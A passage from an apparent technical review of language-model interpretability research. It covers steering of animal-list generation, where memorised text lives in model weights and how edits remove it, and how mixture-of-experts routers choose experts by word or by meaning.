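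Category labels such as "water" also became stronger in the lens before a switch, although the model was not about to write them. The label of the coming category rose most and peaked at the switch. Other labels rose less, then dropped sharply at the switch.

The team also looked for a general sign of switching that didn't depend on the new category. They trained a classifier on hidden states to separate switches from other steps, and tested it on categories that were not in the training data. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen switch higher than a randomly chosen step within a category. For Gemma-2-9B, the best AUC was 0.72 just before the new animal and 0.87 at the new animal. Only the first figure measures prediction of a switch, because by the second point the model has already processed the new animal's token and the classifier could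 compare that animal with the earlier ones.

No classifier could get an AUC close to 1 here, because the hidden state before the new animal determines only the probability of a switch, and the sampling software then picks at random. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of switching at half the positions and a 50% chance at the other half. A classifier that output these probabilities exactly would still have an AUC of only about 0.74. So an AUC of 0.72 could mean that the classifier estimates the switching probability quite well, or that the probability varies much more than in this example and the classifier estimates it poorly. Comparing the classifier's ratings with the model's actual switching rate at each position, over many resampled continuations, would distinguish the two.

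### Pushing the list in another direction

Leckie and colleagues tested the lens results by steering. They chose a point within one category and added a vector for another. The vector was either the average of the lens directions for all the animals in the new category or the lens direction for a category word such as "water". In Gemma-2-9B, the next animal belonged to the new category in up to 68% of trials with the average vector and 45% with the category-word vector.

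The 45% figure is more informative than the 68% figure. The 68% came from layer 40 of 42, where adding the direction for "shark" raises the score of "shark" almost directly. The 45% came from layer 32, using a vector for a label that does not name an animal. Later layers must have converted that label into suitable animals, so a representation of the category can influence which animals come next.

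Steering along the general switching direction at layer 26 of the same model raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and steering the other way reduced it to 7%. Random directions of the same strength had less effect at the most effective layers, although steering against switching worked poorly in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering could also damage the list. In one published example, the steered model named "cow" and "goat" four times each among its first 21 animals, apparently because it couldn't move on from farm animals.

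The results suggest that the hidden state before the model names an animal contains information about how likely the model is to stay or leave, and some information about where it will go next. But lists of animals are unusual text, with regularly spaced commas and an instruction to avoid repetition. Leckie and colleagues acknowledge that the same dynamics may not appear in natural prose or in larger models.

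### Several continuations or one favourite

A hidden state might represent several continuations at once with similar strength, or it might favour one and carry only weak traces of others. The clearest evidence that one state can represent more than one candidate comes from Claude's couplet, where the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. This was a single state in a single run, so averaging over different texts can't have produced the overlap.

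The animal lists provide less direct evidence because the label scores are averages over many switches. Suppose "water" has an average score of 0.3 just before switches to pets. Its score could be 0.3 every time, alongside a stronger score for "pet". Or it could be 1 before three in ten of the switches and 0 before the rest, with "pet" absent whenever "water" is present. The two labels are present in the same hidden state only in the first case. Leckie and colleagues interpret the rise and fall of the labels as competition in which one category wins, but the averages alone can't distinguish between these cases.

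The drop in the losing labels at the switch is also ambiguous, because the new animal seems to be part of the text by then. Once the list contains "hamster", words related to sea animals become less relevant, so the label "water" should weaken whether or not the categories had competed before.

Suppressing the most likely continuation shows that the model can produce another one, but not that the model already represented it. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Claude could end its line with "habit". But the first line still ended in "grab it", and later positions could attend to those words and compute a new rhyme. To rule this out, a researcher would have to block positions after the line break from attending to the first line.

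In the belief-state account, the two possibilities differ only in degree. A state contains a weight for each possible source, and the weights may be equal, such as 0.5 and 0.5, or unequal, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The same network could give several continuations similar weights after one prompt and strongly favour one continuation after a different prompt. Most of the evidence here fits unequal weights. Claude wrote "rabbit" although "habit" was also active, and the label of the coming animal category was stronger on average than the other labels before the switch.

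Unequal weights also don't mean that the rhyme word is already fixed. The line about the rabbit begins "His hunger was", which fits "habit" just as well. The next word in the original line, "like", points to "rabbit", but if the software had drawn "a" instead, the line could have ended with "a powerful habit". The line can therefore end with a word that had less weight at the line break, without the hidden state having to leave a stable region.

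The openings proposed for the interpolation test, which suggest the meal to different degrees, could also show whether the state at "lamb" contains graded weights or a single choice. A researcher would sample many completions of each opening and compare the lens scores for words such as "fleece" and "dinner" with the share of completions that became the rhyme or the meal. If the state contains graded weights, the scores should change steadily as the shares do. If it contains a single choice, the score for the chosen continuation should stay high until the shares are nearly equal and then fall abruptly.

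## Memorised text and expert routing

A region of representation space contains hidden states, but "region" can also mean a part of the network, such as a layer, an attention head or a group of weights. A model has probably memorised the nursery rhyme but usually has to compose a sentence about a meal, so the two completions might rely on different parts of the network.

States at different positions in the space don't necessarily use different parts of the model. For example, a feedforward unit might compute max(0, u · x − b), where x is the state. Changing x at right angles to u doesn't affect the unit's output, so two states can be far apart and still activate it equally. If two nearby states are on opposite sides of its threshold, only one of them activates it.

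### Early searches for memorised text

To study recall, researchers need text that a model could hardly produce without having memorised it. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used phrases such as "crying over spilt milk", where general knowledge of English would also allow "wine" or "water". After removing idioms that language models could complete from a fragment, they had 814 left. GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of these correctly, which the team counted as memorised. "Mary had a little lamb" would fail their criteria because it has more than one plausible continuation.

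They applied the logit lens after each layer and followed the word the model finally predicted. For memorised idioms, the lower layers moved this word close to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed near zero. The upper layers then raised the probability sharply to more than 0.6. For other idioms and for Wikipedia text, the probability ended at about 0.2 and the two phases were less distinct. Part of the difference in probability may arise because a well-known idiom has one right ending and ordinary text has many.

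The team also removed most of the feedforward output in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Medium. This often changed the predicted word when the layers were early in the network, but rarely when they were late. They tested only memorised idioms, so the result doesn't show that recall depends on the early layers more than other predictions do.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the weights involved in memorisation. They used GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, and found 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens it reproduced exactly from the first 50. They computed gradients, which measure how much a small change to each weight would change the loss. Memorised paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs. One low-layer attention head stood out, and it attended mostly to rare words.

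Next, they trained the model to stop reciting these paragraphs while keeping its other continuations the same. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients disrupted recitation more than changing all the weights did, and it disrupted other text less. Changing a random 0.1% did not work. But even the best version altered some of the other continuations.

Replacing a single word in the prompt could also stop the recitation. In one case, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, shortened the match by 45 tokens. The model mostly still wrote sensible text after such replacements, so it had switched from reciting to composing new text.

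Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that models use a separate mechanism to recite memorised text. They continued training two copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on almost the same data, but inserted extra texts into one copy's data until it had memorised them. The other copy was not trained on these texts, yet it correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens.

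For the remaining tokens, the team moved activations from the first copy into the second. This could make the second copy produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. They also tried moving only the input to an attention or feedforward block, so that the second copy's own weights computed the block's output. In most layers, this kept more than half of the effect, so recall relies heavily on weights that learned ordinary language. In a few low layers, it kept only about 30%, which suggests that those layers store some of the memorised information.

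They also retested methods for removing memorised text, including the one that changes 0.1% of the weights. After either of two such methods, they could still extract 22% of the texts in full with the original prompts. When they shifted the start or end of the prompt or swapped in similar words, the figure rose to 56%. The methods had changed the model's response to particular prompts but left much of the text in the model.

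### Weights that few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides weight matrices into directions instead of heads or units. A direction's curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in that direction. If a direction matters for many texts, its curvature stays high when averaged over a large sample. A direction that matters for only one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage but adds little to the average. Directions with low average curvature should therefore be the ones used to recite memorised text.

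The method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

Each v_j is a direction in the input to the matrix, each u_i is a direction in its output, and C_ij is the strength of the connection between them. The estimated curvature of a piece is λ_i μ_j, where λ_i measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along u_i and μ_j measures how active inputs are along v_j. If λ and μ each take the values 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 9, 3, 3 and 1. An edit that keeps at least 60% of the total curvature of 16 retains the piece with curvature 9 and one of the pieces with curvature 3, and deletes the rest.

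The team applied this edit to the feedforward blocks in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so the edit made other text somewhat harder to predict. The edited model's scores were 95–106% of the original's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original up to "20 + 80 + 160", then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

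Facts and arithmetic also relied on the deleted weights, so those weights did not store only recited passages. Other text also activated these directions. At the input to one layer, memorised text activated the lower-curvature half of them only 23.1% more strongly than other text did.

Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edit gave every token a 5% chance of coming out wrong, only about 8.5% of 48-token passages would survive intact, even if the edit had nothing to do with memory. But another edit in the study, trained to suppress a particular set of passages, left 60% of the historical quotations intact even though it raised perplexity to 23.6, slightly more than the curvature edit did. General damage to the model therefore doesn't determine how much recitation survives.

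The other edit deleted the weakest components of some weight matrices without measuring curvature. It left 17.5% of the quotations intact at a perplexity of 22.5, almost the same result as the curvature edit. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit did better, leaving 27.7% of the quotations intact compared with 39.6% for the other edit. Recitation seems unusually sensitive to the loss of minor weight components, but measuring curvature may not be the only way to find them.

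### A recited and a new continuation of one opening

Most of these comparisons use different passages for recited and composed text, so the two also differ in subject and wording. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, compared two continuations of the same opening. They started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M recites perfectly and shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting. They then added either the memorised next token or the token the model predicted instead. In one passage, which describes a man as "a Pakistani", the memorised token is "field", from "field hockey", and the model predicted "politician".

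The team treated the network as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to a later one. They looked for a small set of edges, called a circuit, that could switch the model between the two behaviours. When they replaced the signals on 141 edges (0.43% of the total) with those from the other continuation, the memorised token was the top prediction in 13% of cases instead of 97%. Replacing the signals on all edges had the same effect. A circuit of 14 edges did about as well, though the team is sceptical of a circuit that small.

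The 141 edges came from a second task, used to find the point where recitation begins. Circuits from that task also worked on the two-continuation task, but circuits from the two-continuation task worked poorly on the second. Lasy and colleagues infer that the components that start a recitation can also continue it, but that those used only to continue it can't start it.

A simpler explanation for the two-continuation result may be that the important edges just carry the identity of the last word. "Hockey" is likely after "field" and unlikely after "politician", whether or not the model has memorised the article. The other task has a similar problem. In one of its pairs, the memorised token is a full stop, and the contrasting text about another athlete also leads to a full stop without being memorised. Patching between these texts could transfer a preference for a full stop rather than a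 signal to recite the memorised text.

Editing the 14-edge circuit also stopped recitation in computer code, emails and web pages, as one would expect if the circuit carries information about the last word in any kind of text. Forcing the model back to the memorised text was harder. On web pages, this raised the share of memorised tokens only from 5.2% to 23.8%. The team did not measure how these edits affect unrelated text.

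A fuller experiment would follow both continuations well beyond the point where they split. A researcher could sample completions of many famous openings and keep those that produced both a recited and a new continuation. The researcher would then delete low-curvature weights and calculate, for each completion,

damage = average of (log p before the edit − log p after the edit)

over its tokens, always with the original text before each token. One early mistake then couldn't ruin the rest of the score.

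Recited text is usually very predictable, and that alone might change how an edit affects it. The experiment therefore needs a third kind of text that is equally predictable but new, such as an invented verse that the prompt has already repeated several times. If the edit disrupted the rhyme more than the invented verse, that would be good evidence that recitation relies on different weights.

### Models that use only some of their parts

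Unlike the models described so far in this section, which use every weight for every token, a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its feedforward weights unused for each token, though its attention works the same way. Many or all of its layers have a set of feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 experts in a layer, and the Mixtral models select two of eight.

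*MASKerade* (2026) states the usual rule. The router multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix R with one row per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ g_e F_e(h), where g_e = p_e / (sum of p over the chosen experts)

Here F_e(h) is the output of expert e, and k is at least two. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the router picks the top two, the first gets a weight of 73% and the second 27%, and the other two are not run.

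Expert a scores higher than expert b whenever (r_a − r_b) · h is positive, where r_a and r_b are their rows of R. Flat borders therefore divide representation space into regions, each using a different set of experts. If the third expert's score rises from 0 to just above 1, it replaces the second and immediately gets a weight of 27%. The layer's output jumps at that border unless the two experts produce nearly the same output.

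These regions need not match clusters of hidden states, because the router ignores much of the vector. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with R h_blind = 0

For example, suppose the router's rows for two experts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are 50 apart but get the same scores. The states (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) are only about 1.4 apart, but the two experts swap ranks. The chosen experts still process the whole vector, including the part that doesn't affect the router's scores.

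All completions of the lamb prompt share their hidden states up to "lamb", so they also use the same experts up to that point.

### Routing by word or by meaning

After "lamb", completions may use different experts simply because their words differ. In early mixture-of-experts models, researchers found experts for particular kinds of token, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs, but little sign of experts for topics. To separate word from meaning, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, in either the same sense or different senses. They gave each sentence to a model, asked it to define the word, and counted how many experts the two runs had in common. To compare models with different numbers of experts, they calculated

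score = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (maximum overlap − chance overlap)

Two random sets of eight experts chosen from 256 share 0.25 experts on average, so an overlap of five would score (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.61.

In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense. The difference was largest in the middle layers, as it was for distances between word vectors in Scott and colleagues' study. It was also larger in the bigger models, but Olson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts per layer and was trained differently, so size may not be the reason. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, so the choice of experts may reflect the topic rather than the sense.

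Later work also finds that context affects routing. Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths through the experts differed visibly between colons in Python type annotations, colons in clock times and colons that introduce something. Individual experts handled unrelated kinds of material, but the sequence of experts over several layers was more specific. For example, "overseas" shared a nine-layer path in gpt-oss-20b with two Chinese words of similar meaning.

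The team also clustered the two parts of the hidden state separately. In samples of ten tokens per cluster, clusters of the router-visible part had 4.3 different tokens on average. Clusters of the other part had 1.1, so most samples contained one token repeated. In the middle layers, the router-visible part had little information about which token was present, but it had more in the first and last layers. The colon example is less conclusive than it looks, because a colon in a clock time usually follows a digit and one in a type annotation follows a variable name. The paths could reflect these neighbouring tokens rather than the colon's function.

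*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) extends the control by comparing the experts that Qwen used to produce the same token, the marker that closes its turn. The routes still separated ten problems, with less than 5% of neighbouring routes coming from a different problem. The current token alone therefore doesn't determine the route, though traces of each problem's wording might be enough to separate the routes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the experts used for identical tokens differed by 86% depending on the context. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how much the experts differ between two contexts with the same meaning.

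Huang, Tang and colleagues argue in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that routers typically rely on shallow or isolated token representations and make inconsistent choices across layers. They propose a router that receives more context. What experts specialise in may also depend on whether the router assigns single tokens or whole texts. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), Fan and colleagues found in 2024 that routing each token separately often produces experts that specialise in shallow features of syntax, while sending a whole text to one expert encourages experts to specialise by subject.

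Both accounts can be partly right. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied individual units inside the experts of six models. For texts in areas such as medicine, mathematics and code, they selected the 6.25% of units in each layer that contributed most. Two samples from the same area shared 58–74% of these units, while samples from different areas shared 15–24%. Some of the sharing between areas came from common tokens. But when they compared only tokens that occurred in every area, most of the gap between same-area and different-area sharing remained, so different vocabulary can't fully explain it.

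Units specific to one area were spread over experts that also served other areas, but they were still concentrated enough to affect routing. Experts with unusually many of them received a larger share of that area's tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. This explains how a topic can influence routing even if no expert is devoted to it. Format mattered too, as multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks from the same area shared only about 35% of their selected units. A nursery rhyme and a restaurant review might therefore use different units because one is verse and the other prose, regardless of their topics.

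Different experts don't necessarily do different work either. Olson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with random routing performed about as well as models with the usual routing. There is some evidence that the differences matter, because Zhou and colleagues removed the units selected for an area and found that models rely on them. In the lamb example, a researcher could force the word "was" in "its gravy was" through the experts that the model used for "was" in "its fleece was". If "thick" stayed about as probable as before, the two sets of experts would be largely interchangeable at that word.
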